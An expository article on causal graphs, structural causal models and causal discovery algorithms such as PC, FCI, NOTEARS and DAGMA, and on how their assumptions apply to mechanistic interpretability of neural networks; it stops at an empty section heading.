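# Causal graphs and causal discovery inside neural networks

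## Causal graphs and a neural network described as one

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Each node represents a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first variable can change the second while everything else is held fixed. The method originated in the statistics of the 1920s, especially in the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists later adopted it, and more recently so did people who study the insides of neural networks.

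A neural network is a program made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions. Its numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and every intermediate value (an activation), but the printout explains almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the activations produce that behaviour. Many of its questions are causal, such as which parts of the network cause a behaviour and which are merely active at the same time.

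### Arrows, functions and interventions

Nearly all the graphs in this field are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which arrows join nodes and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A DAG shows which variables a node depends on, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds a function for each node that computes its value from its parents. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write such a model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of outside variables, which nothing in the model determines, and V is the set of inside variables. F contains one function for each inside variable, and P(U) is a probability distribution over the outside variables. All the randomness comes from P(U), because the functions determine V once U has a value.

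Their smallest example is a dice game. Roll two dice, U₁ and U₂, and record only the sum X = U₁ + U₂ and the difference Y = U₁ − U₂. The difference is zero one time in six. If you observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference must be zero. Now suppose someone writes 2 for the sum whatever the dice show. This is an intervention, written do(X = 2). It replaces X's function with the constant 2 and leaves every other function alone, so the arrows into X disappear. The difference is still zero one time in six, because setting X doesn't affect Y.

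The dice in this game are confounders, which are common causes of X and Y. They make X and Y vary together although neither affects the other. A mediator is a node on a path from cause to effect that carries some of the effect. A collider is a node that two arrows point into, such as the sum of the two dice.

### Chain, fork and collider

A causal graph also predicts which variables will look related in recorded data, using a rule called d-separation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) describes d-separation as the basic link between causes and probabilities. Stating the rule takes only three small patterns.

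In a chain, X → M → Y, X and Y are related through the mediator M. Suppose training improves a runner's fitness, and fitness improves her race time. Hours of training then predict race times across all runners, but not among runners of equal fitness (if the graph is right and training affects race times in no other way). Statisticians call comparing only cases with the same M "conditioning on M", and in a chain it removes the relation between X and Y.

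It does the same in a fork, X ← C → Y, where C is a confounder. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings storms, so the needle predicts storms, even though moving it by hand doesn't cause them. Among days with the same pressure, the needle no longer predicts them.

In a collider, X → K ← Y, conditioning on K has the opposite effect and creates a relation between X and Y that was not there before. For example, the rolls of two dice are unrelated, but a player who knows that their sum is 7 and sees a 3 on the first die knows that the second shows a 4.

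A path between two nodes is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains the middle node of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. When Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in any data the model generates, provided the outside variables are independent of one another. Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data use this rule in reverse, inferring the arrows from the independences in a dataset.

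### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what we can learn about Y from seeing X. The second, intervention, covers what happens to Y if someone sets X. The third, counterfactuals, covers what Y would have been in a single past case had X been different.

The answers can point in opposite directions. In an invented drug trial from Bareinboim and colleagues' chapter, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who have it. Among treated patients 74% survive, compared with 32% of the untreated. Yet if everyone got the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody got it, 40% would. The drug harms patients who lack resistance, but resistance is a confounder that makes the drug look beneficial. At the third level,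 about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment can establish that figure directly, because those patients are dead, so it is calculated from the model's functions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the next.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal language in interpretability, applies the three levels to a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activation of one layer and y the model's response.

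| Level | Question about the layer | What a yes supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y given h) | Does h differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers? | An observer can predict refusal from h |
| Intervention, P(y given do(h = h′)) | If someone overwrites h with a chosen value, does the refusal rate change? | Editing h changes refusal on the prompts in the test |
| Counterfactual, y under h′ for one observed prompt | On this prompt, which drew a harmful answer, would a different h have produced a refusal? | On this forward pass, that edit would have produced a refusal |

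In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half can be read as stronger causal statements than their evidence supports. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they had to assign to causal levels themselves. It therefore measures loose wording and is only weak evidence of how many findings are wrong.

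### The forward pass as a structural causal model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. One such calculation is a forward pass. At each token position the network keeps a long vector of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

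h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream entering the layer, and h″ is the stream leaving it. The attention block, Attn, is a sum of several attention heads that run in parallel. Heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a larger vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the larger vector are the MLP's neurons.

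In an SCM of a neural network, the prompt is the only outside variable. The inside variables are the output and the network's components, which may be heads, MLP layers or single neurons, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. The weights and architecture determine the functions, and P(U) is the distribution of prompts the researcher chooses for testing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use "the compute graph is the causal graph" as a section heading in *The Hydra Effect*. They add that this is a claim about the network's own arithmetic. Whether a network has learned anything about causes in the outside world is a separate question.

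The edges come from the addition. Write out the stream after several layers and it is simply

token encoding + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + …

so a head in layer 9 takes in the output of every component in layers 1 to 8, each as one term of a sum. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, this is why the graph has arrows between layers that are not neighbours. There are a lot of them. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, or 156 components. Count the arrows among them, plus those from the token encoding and into the output, and the total is 11,611. It climbs again when researchers give each head a separate node at every token position, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

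The stream also limits what any one component can mediate. No single head or MLP can be the middle of a chain from prompt to output, because information can always bypass it through the stream. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that to cut the input off from the output, one has to take the stream after the component's output is added, at all token positions together. Those values together form the middle of the chain.

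Interventions on a causal graph have direct equivalents in the network. Ablating a component replaces its activation with zero, an average or another neutral value, as in do(A = 0). Activation patching replaces it with its value on another prompt x′, written do(A = a(x′)), and everything downstream is recomputed. Researchers can also intervene on a single edge, such as the one from A to B. Because B's input is a sum, they can replace A's term in that sum while every other component receives A's ordinary output. However, each component normalises (rescales) the stream before using it, and the scale depends on all the earlier contributions at once, so the terms are not perfectly separate. Barez and colleagues treat the scale as a constant for a given input, which is an approximation once an intervention changes the stream.

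Nodes can be features as well as components. A feature is a direction or subspace of the activations treated as one variable, whether or not people can name it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to reconstruct the network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can record, plot or overwrite how strongly each feature is active. The reconstruction is approximate, so a graph over SAE features misses part of the network's activations.

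### What this graph offers that most sciences lack

The network's architecture determines which arrows the causal graph can contain and which way they point before anyone collects data, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue for every arrow. Influence runs from earlier layers to later ones and, in a language model of this kind, never from a later token position to an earlier one. So one of the hardest problems in ordinary causal inference, deciding whether X affects Y or Y affects X, mostly does not arise between components.

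Interventions are also exact, in that do(A = a) changes A and affects other variables only through A. A drug, by contrast, does many things to the body besides the one being tested. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this precision with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or manipulate as precisely. Brains are the closest comparison. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), researchers have far more access to an artificial network than experiments allow even on the roundworm *C. elegans*, one of the simplest animals neuroscientists study.

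And runs repeat. Biological neurons can fire differently in two identical experiments, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) observes. In a network, for a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention, every activation and the output come out the same, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, locates all the randomness of such an experiment in the choice of prompts and interventions. (A chatbot's replies do vary. That happens after the forward pass, when software draws a token from the probabilities.)

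Because a network's runs can be repeated, it is feasible to answer counterfactual questions, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Pearl set counterfactuals apart from experiments because nobody can re-run a trial on people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, breaks counterfactual reasoning into three steps: work out which outside conditions produced the observed case (abduction), change the variable in question (action), and compute forward (prediction). Abduction is normally the hard step, but with a network the outside condition is the prompt, which the researcher already has.

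Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This looks too strong for claims about a component, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the component's activation changed, specify what else stays fixed, and observe the result. The doubt is much more justified for claims about honesty or toxicity, because nobody knows for certain which activation to change.

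Intervening on individual neurons to find causal links is nearly worthless, though. Bleher notes that it reveals a link, however weak, from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, which reproduces the architecture.

### Two components that always agree

A toy network with two components shows what a list of possible arrows does not determine. The prompt sets a single bit u, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Components A and B both copy it, so A = u and B = u. The output is Y = B. The arrows are u → A, u → B and B → Y.

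Across recorded prompts, A and B both always equal Y, so each predicts the output perfectly. Recording more prompts cannot show which one determines Y, because a network with Y = A would produce exactly the same records, all zeros or all ones. In terms of d-separation, the path A ← u → B → Y is open, and u is a confounder of A and Y. Conditioning on u would block the path, but in this network it would also stop A from varying.

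A single patched run is enough to distinguish this network from its rival. Changing A does not affect the output, which is 1 half the time under both do(A = 1) and do(A = 0). Changing B does, since the output is always 1 under do(B = 1) and always 0 under do(B = 0). The counterfactuals are consistent with this. On a prompt with u = 1, the output would still have been 1 if A had been 0, but it would have been 0 if B had been 0.

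In a real transformer, the diagram would contain one more arrow. A adds its output to the residual stream, which connects it to everything later, including the final output. If the later weights multiply A's contribution by zero, that arrow still exists, but A has no effect through it.

### The three graphs that remain unknown

We already know how a network is wired, so anyone who claims to have a method for discovering a causal graph inside it must be looking for something else. There are three candidates.

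The first is the subgraph that matters for a particular behaviour, which researchers call a circuit. In the toy network it is u → B → Y, with A left out. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 11,611 arrows can be in or out, so the number of candidate subgraphs is about 3,500 digits long, too many to test. Papers also define success differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* requires a circuit to be sparse and responsible for the behaviour, while *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires it to fully reproduce the model's input-output behaviour on its own. Circuits are usually narrow in scope. Most discovery methods explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues point out, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to trace.

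A circuit search starts from a given set of nodes, but the right choice of nodes is also unknown. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, the places where computation happens, from features, the variables that activations represent. The two need not correspond one to one, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things and a single concept may be spread across thousands of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options for nodes, from full layers to single neurons to directions that match no neuron. Even if the nodes are restricted to groups of neurons, a layer with n neurons offers 2ⁿ choices.

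A badly chosen node can leave an intervention without a definite effect. Suppose someone studying the toy network treats S = A + B as a single variable. S predicts Y perfectly, since it is 0 or 2 on every ordinary prompt. But do(S = 1) gives an output of 0 if A supplies the 1, and an output of 1 if B does. The effect is ambiguous because S combines B, which affects the output, with A, which does not.

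The third unknown is a smaller graph that summarises the computation. Even a correct circuit over well-chosen nodes can be too large to understand. Geiger and colleagues observe that we already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, yet still do not understand it. They want a high-level causal model, a small graph of meaningful variables, each explicitly matched to some part of the network. For a network that adds three numbers, the graph might have a variable for the sum of the first two, to which the third is then added. This graph need not be a subgraph of the wiring, since one of its variables may correspond to a direction spread over hundreds of neurons.

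Such a summary is testable because it has to hold under interventions as well as on ordinary prompts. For example, the toy network can be modeled as u → M → Y, where M copies u and Y copies M. On runs without interventions, this model fits equally well whether M stands for A or B. But it also predicts that when u = 1, setting M to 0 changes the output to 0. Setting B to 0 has this effect, while setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the model is right about the network only if M stands for B.

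## How graph-learning algorithms work and which of their assumptions a network breaks

A single patched run showed that B, not A, determines the output of the toy network. Causal discovery developed in fields like epidemiology and economics, where nobody can make such a run. It is a family of algorithms that take a table of measurements, with a row for each case and a column for each variable, and return a causal graph of the variables.

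For a neural network, the rows of the data table would be prompts and the columns activations. We already know the wiring, but not which arrows carry an effect between the chosen columns on those prompts. Those arrows form a subgraph of the wiring if the columns are components, but they don't appear in the wiring diagram if the columns are features.

### PC: delete edges, then orient them

Trying every graph is impractical, because ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ DAGs. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, instead starts by connecting every pair of variables and then deletes edges. In the University of Edinburgh lecture course *Methods for Causal Inference*, Khamseh works through an example with four variables whose true graph is A → C ← B with C → D.

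Let A be whether a car has fuel, B whether its battery is charged, C whether it starts, and D whether its driver gets to work on time. Other faults can also keep the car from starting, so A and B do not fully determine C. The algorithm's input is a record of these four variables on many mornings.

| Conditioning on | Independence in the data | Edge deleted | Edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D |
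| nothing | A and B | A–B | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D |
| C | A and D | A–D | A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D |
| C | B and D | B–D | A–C, B–C, C–D |

Fuel and battery are unrelated, so the algorithm first deletes the edge A–B. Fuel predicts punctuality across all mornings, but not among mornings when the car started or among mornings when it didn't, so the algorithm also deletes the edge between fuel and punctuality. Tests with larger conditioning sets delete no more edges.

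PC then orients the edges. A and B have no edge between them but share the neighbour C. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and B would be dependent without conditioning on C. They were independent, so C must be a collider, which gives A → C ← B. If D also pointed into C, then C would be a collider between A and D, and conditioning on C would have made them dependent instead of separating them. The last edge must therefore be C → D, and PC has recovered the whole graph.

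PC is fast on sparse graphs because, when it tests a pair of variables, it only needs to condition on their current neighbours. But it bases each decision on a statistical test of limited data, and if it wrongly deletes an edge early, that changes which tests it runs later.

### When the data cannot fix the arrows

Without the battery, the true graph is A → C → D, and the only independence is between A and D given C. The reversed chain A ← C ← D and the fork A ← C → D imply exactly the same independence, so PC returns A – C – D with no arrowheads. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and no amount of recorded data can distinguish them without further assumptions.

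Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. *Guide, Not Bind* (Sundararaman, Girdhar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this test to Verma and Pearl. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no edge between them. A v-structure requires three variables, so with only two, X → Y and Y → X are always equivalent.

In a transformer, the order of the layers usually determines such directions. PC must still find which edges exist, and for that it relies on an assumption about missing edges.

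### The faithfulness assumption

PC deletes an edge whenever it finds an independence. This is safe only under the faithfulness assumption, that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. (Circuit faithfulness is unrelated; it measures how well a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour.) Deleting edges relies on one part of this assumption, adjacency faithfulness, which requires that two variables joined by an edge stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*).

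Effects that cancel violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects balance exactly, pills and thrombosis are independent. PC then deletes the edge between them and treats pregnancy as a collider, so it returns a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy. Marx and colleagues note that no independence test can detect this mistake, because the wrong graph implies the same independences that the data contain. Similarly, Khamseh points out that a thermostat is designed to keep the indoor temperature independent of the outdoor temperature.

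If the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a continuous range, exact cancellation would have probability zero. But with limited data a near-cancellation looks like an exact one, and Marx and colleagues cite evidence that such cases occur surprisingly often. Trained weights are also not drawn at random, and a network in which one component compensates for another would behave much like the thermostat.

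PC can also miss edges when no effects cancel. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, with an occasional random flip. Each coin alone is independent of Y, so PC deletes every edge in its first round, although the two coins together predict Y well. Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption that allows a variable to depend on two others jointly but on neither alone. This makes the triple detectable, but if there are no other variables, one cannot tell from the data which of the three is the effect. In a network, the layer order could supply that information.

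### FCI and hidden common causes

PC also assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that any common cause of two columns is itself a column in the table. The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm does not make this assumption.

Suppose the true graph is A → C ← L → D ← B, and nobody recorded L. In the data, C and D are related, A is related only to C, and B only to D. A and D are independent without conditioning on C, so C must be a collider between them, which puts an arrowhead at the C end of C–D. Likewise, B and C are independent without conditioning on D, which puts an arrowhead at the D end. An edge in a DAG can't have two arrowheads, but FCI allows both and writes C ↔ D, meaning that neither causes the other and that they share a hidden common cause.

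Hidden confounders also remove the guarantee that PC's search among neighbours gives the right result, according to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), so FCI tries conditioning sets from further away as well. FCI handles more cases than PC but can leave more of the graph undetermined. In the same example, FCI cannot determine whether A causes C or the two share another hidden cause, so it marks A's end of the edge with a circle. Khamseh lists FCI as correct even with hidden confounders, provided that data is unlimited and faithfulness holds.

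### NOTEARS and DAGMA: from search to optimisation

Score-based methods look for the graph that best fits the data. NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced, turns that search into an ordinary optimisation problem. Let X be the data table, with n rows and d columns, and let W be a d × d matrix whose entry wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. NOTEARS minimises

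(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

XW is a prediction of each column from the others, so the first term is the squared prediction error. The second term sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes small ones towards zero. Without the constraint, the best fit would predict causes from their effects as readily as the reverse, and the graph would be full of loops.

The constrained quantity is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. W∘W is W with each entry squared, so negative weights can't cancel positive ones. The diagonal of its kth power gives, for each node, the total weight of all k-step round trips that start and end there. The matrix exponential adds up all the powers, dividing the kth by k!, and the trace (tr) sums the diagonal. Subtracting d removes the trace of the zeroth power, the identity matrix, which doesn't correspond to any round trip.

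For two nodes with a weight a in one direction and b in the other, the constraint function equals 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is 1.09 when both weights are 1, about 0.01 when a is 1 and b is 0.1, and zero when b is zero. Because the function is smooth, standard optimisers can use its gradient. Zheng and colleagues implemented the method in about 50 lines of Python. It is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may not be the best graph.

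DAGMA replaces the constraint function with

−log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s,

where I is the identity matrix and s is a chosen positive number. For two nodes and s = 1 this becomes −log(1 − a²b²), which is again zero only if one direction is missing. The formula needs a restricted domain: s must exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue of W∘W, which makes sI − W∘W what mathematicians call an M-matrix. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, give an example of what goes wrong outside it. Two nodes that each point to themselves with a squared weight of 2 give a determinant of 1 when s = 1, so the function is zero although both nodes are loops.

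DAGMA's advantage over NOTEARS is greatest for long loops. The exponential in NOTEARS divides the contribution of a k-step round trip by k!, while DAGMA's log-determinant (with s = 1) divides it only by k. For a ring of ten nodes with every squared weight equal to 0.5, the NOTEARS function is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is easy to mistake for zero, while DAGMA's is about 0.001. Bello and colleagues also report that DAGMA's function is about ten times faster to compute.

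Both constraints guarantee only that the learned graph contains no loops. The directions of its edges come from the fit to the data, and a least-squares fit can reverse an edge when the variables are measured in different units.

### How a change of units reverses an arrow

Let A have variance 1 and let B = 2A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, so B has variance 5. A graph's score is the total variance it leaves unexplained. In A → B, nothing predicts A, so its full variance of 1 counts, and B adds only the noise variance of 1, for a total of 2. In B → A, B's full variance of 5 counts, and A adds the 0.2 that remains after predicting it from B, for a total of 5.2.

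| Units | Unexplained by A → B | Unexplained by B → A |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 |
| B divided by 10 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Least squares selects the direction with the smaller total squared error, which in the original units is the true one. Merely converting B from millimetres to centimetres, which divides its values by 10, reverses the arrow. Rescaling both variables to have the same variance produces a tie.

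*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that with two variables, least squares always draws the arrow from the one with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. This is correct if the noise in both has equal variance. A linear model with equal noise variances is provably identifiable from observational data alone, because variance accumulates downstream. But a researcher who doesn't know the right units can't know whether the condition holds, and shared units don't guarantee it. In the paper's example, a dart player's distance from the board affects how far each dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, yet the effect may vary less than the cause.

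This weakness went unnoticed for a while because variance tends to increase from cause to effect in simulated test data. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a node of lower variance to one of higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs, where a crude baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it did as well as the leading algorithms.

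Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found the same problem in a four-variable simulation. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the raw data but reversed an arrow when they scaled every variable to unit variance. LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers direction from non-Gaussian noise, recovered the right graph before and after scaling. When they multiplied one variable by larger and larger factors, NOTEARS moved it from the start of the graph to the end.

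In the largest comparison, *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested 12 algorithms. They counted how many edges one must add, delete or reverse to correct each algorithm's graph. On linear graphs with ten nodes, NOTEARS needed 1.5 corrections on average and DAGMA needed 1.2. After standardisation, they needed 18.0 and 17.9. PC needed 12.4 both before and after, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its independences. However, the scoring favoured PC by counting every edge it left without a direction as correct. Random guesses needed about 26 corrections.

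One repair is to weight each variable's errors by its noise variance, but Kaiser and Sipos point out that these variances are unknown in real data. Yi and colleagues cite more recent work in which a different loss makes linear methods insensitive to scale. This removes the false arrow but does not establish the true direction. For two Gaussian variables with unknown noise variances, A → B and B → A are equivalent, so no score can reliably tell which is correct.

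Variance could increase along the causal order in a network's activations by accident. Suppose the columns of the data are the residual stream after successive layers, and each layer adds a contribution of variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the rest. The variances are then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting by variance reproduces the layer order whatever the network computes. Least squares would tend to find that order too. This is an inference from how the stream adds up, and real contributions can overlap or cancel. It also depends on the choice of columns, since the variance of the separate outputs of heads and MLPs need not grow with depth. Still, a graph whose arrows follow the layer order would be poor evidence that the algorithm had found anything, especially since that order is already known.

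### Determinism, the main obstacle in a network

Some of the assumptions hold for a network. A forward pass has no loops, so a DAG is the right kind of graph. The layer order can be given to the algorithm as a list of forbidden arrows, which is safe to enforce because the order is certain. Mistaken bans are dangerous, though. When Sundararaman and colleagues wrongly forbade a true edge in simulations, their algorithm suppressed it in 87–97% of trials, despite a built-in check meant to lift bans that conflicted with the data. The same risk arises if a node combines activations from several layers, because it then has no definite place in the order.

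Other assumptions also fit networks badly. Basic NOTEARS assumes linear relationships, but network components are nonlinear. Rows of the table should be independent, but tokens from the same document are not. The most serious problem is that nearly all of these methods require every variable to have some randomness of its own, while in a network all the randomness comes from the prompt.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes how PC can fail when one variable is an exact function of another. Suppose X → Y → Z, with Y = f(X). For instance, X is a whole number from 1 to 4, Y records whether X is even, and Z is a copy of Y that flips one time in ten. PC tests whether Y and Z are independent given X. Y is constant at each value of X, so the test finds no dependence and PC deletes the Y–Z edge. PC then tests X and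 Z given Y, correctly finds them independent because Y blocks the path, and deletes the X–Z edge. Z is left with no edges, even though it matches Y in nine cases out of ten.

Like Y, every component of a network is fully determined by other columns once the table contains all its inputs. In the toy network, u, A, B and Y are identical columns, so conditioning on any one of them makes the other three constant. PC therefore deletes nearly every edge, and any edge that survives does so only because of the order of the tests.

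A fuller table violates faithfulness, but leaving columns out usually violates causal sufficiency. If the table omits some of a component's inputs, the component's output looks partly random again, but the omitted activations usually feed other components too, which makes them hidden common causes. FCI allows hidden common causes but still assumes faithfulness, so it can handle the sparser table only if enough unexplained variation remains.

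*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between candidate circuits, concludes that no faithful DAG exists over a network's activations, because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. This is right if the record of activations is complete. The post also says that determinism breaks d-separation, which is only partly true. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) explains that every independence d-separation predicts still holds. But an independence no longer implies a missing arrow, and PC consists almost entirely of inferences of that kind.

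Using larger nodes solves part of the problem. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can hold between whole vectors even when it fails among the numbers inside a vector, for example because some are near-duplicates. Treating a head's entire output as one node would therefore hide any duplication within it. It would not help with determinism between layers, because earlier vectors still exactly determine later ones.

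### Repairs for deterministic systems

The obvious repair to PC is to ignore any test in which the conditioning variables determine one of the two variables being compared. In the number example, X determines Y, so PC ignores the test of Y and Z given X and keeps the edge Y–Z. It still removes X–Z, because Y does not fully determine X, and the result is correct. If f were reversible, however, Y would also determine X, so PC would ignore both tests and keep both edges. *PCD*, a variant of PC in the long-standing causal discovery package Tetrad, adds safeguards of this general kind for exact and nearly exact relations.

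In a fully recorded network, the repair would discard the most important tests. PC removes a false arrow into a component by conditioning on the component's true parents. Because these parents completely determine the component, the repaired algorithm ignores the result. The false arrow stays unless conditioning on some smaller set of variables removes it, so the output becomes more like the wiring diagram again.

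Exact relations between variables also cause problems for score-based search. GES (greedy equivalence search) adds edges while they improve a score, then removes the unnecessary ones. Its usual score, BIC, uses a logarithm to reward small residual variance, so it breaks down when an exact relation makes that variance zero. The *DGES* page of the Python library causal-learn documents a modified version that first looks for the smallest sets of variables in which one is a function of the others, then takes these sets into account in the search. It finds them from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. An eigenvalue of zero means that some weighted sum of the variables is constant, so the method suits linear relations, such as the residual stream being the sum of the outputs written to it. A neuron that applies a nonlinear function to its input generally doesn't produce a zero eigenvalue.

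Yang and colleagues prove exactly when the whole graph of a linear system can be recovered, even with deterministic relations and hidden common causes. They treat each variable as a mixture of independent sources and require every effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The sources must also be separable from the recorded data, for instance because they are non-Gaussian. A component that copies another adds no source, so it fails the condition. They also note that when two variables are exact linear functions of each other, observation can never reveal which causes which. NOTEARS would still draw an arrow between them, and Kaiser and Sipos show that this arrow points from the variable with the lower variance to the one with the higher variance.

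Nonlinear functions sometimes make it possible to tell cause from effect. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work on pairs in which one variable exactly determines the other, where the direction can be recovered if the function carries no information about how the cause is distributed. This condition is doubtful in a network, because training adjusts the functions to the same data that flow through them.

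### Factored space models

Factored space models, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2024, build in determinism. They describe the world as a combination of independent factors, like separate dice, and define every variable as a function of those factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

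In the number example, the two factors are the number and the coin that determines whether Z flips. The history of both X and Y is the number alone, while the history of Z is the number and the coin. Once X is known, Y is constant, so its history is empty and shares no factor with Z's. The model therefore predicts the independence that misled PC. It also places Y before Z, because Y's history is a proper subset of Z's.

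So the framework describes a deterministic system without contradiction, but that doesn't guarantee it can recover a network's arrows. The toy network has only one factor, u, so A, B and the output all have the same history, and those histories don't show that B, rather than A, feeds the output. A real network is harder still, because the factors would have to be independent ingredients of the prompt, and ordinary text doesn't come divided into those.

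### What interventions add

Interventions can distinguish many of the graphs that observation alone cannot. For example, setting C to different values distinguishes the three equivalent graphs over A, C and D. Only D responds in the chain A → C → D, only A responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the fork.

Interventions also supply the missing randomness. In X → Y → Z, setting Y independently of X breaks the exact relation between X and Y, so we can see how Z responds to Y.

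Intervening on one node, however, reveals its descendants, meaning everything downstream of it by any route. Suppose A → B → C, and we want to know whether there is also a direct arrow A → C. With or without that arrow, changing A changes B and C, changing B changes C, and changing C changes nothing else, so interventions on one node at a time cannot in general settle the question. Cancellation can hide a descendant here too. If B = 2A and C = 3B − 6A, then changing A leaves C unchanged, even though A affects C by two routes.

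Changing A while holding B fixed tests for the direct arrow from A to C. In the cancelling example, C now falls by 6 for each unit added to A, so the arrow exists. In general, A is a parent of C if changing A changes C while all the other variables are held at some fixed setting. Testing for direct arrows takes far more experiments than finding what lies downstream of each component. In GPT-2 Small, one intervention per component is enough to map everything downstream, but there are 11,611 possible arrows to test.

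An experimenter may need to try more than one setting of the other variables to find an arrow. If C is 1 only when A and B are both 1, then A has no effect while B is held at 0, and testing only that setting would miss the arrow from A to C. With k other parents that can each be on or off, there are 2ᵏ settings to try, and activations have far more because they take a continuous range of values. Some of these settings may never occur on a real prompt, so an arrow found this way may play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

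## Graphs learned from recorded activations

Recording activations takes much less compute than intervening on them. One forward pass per prompt yields every activation in the network, while testing arrows one at a time takes at least one extra run per arrow. With 16,000 SAE features in each of two layers, there are 256 million possible arrows between them. A method that learned the graph from recordings alone would save nearly all of the compute needed to test them.

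Some researchers have tried to learn causal graphs over a network's internal features from recorded activations. The network's wiring diagram doesn't show these graphs, because it connects components rather than features. Others use a trained transformer's attention weights to learn a graph over its input, such as the words of a film review or the columns of a table. This second kind of graph describes the data, and it can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the same relationships to reach its answers.

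### Causal Concept Graphs

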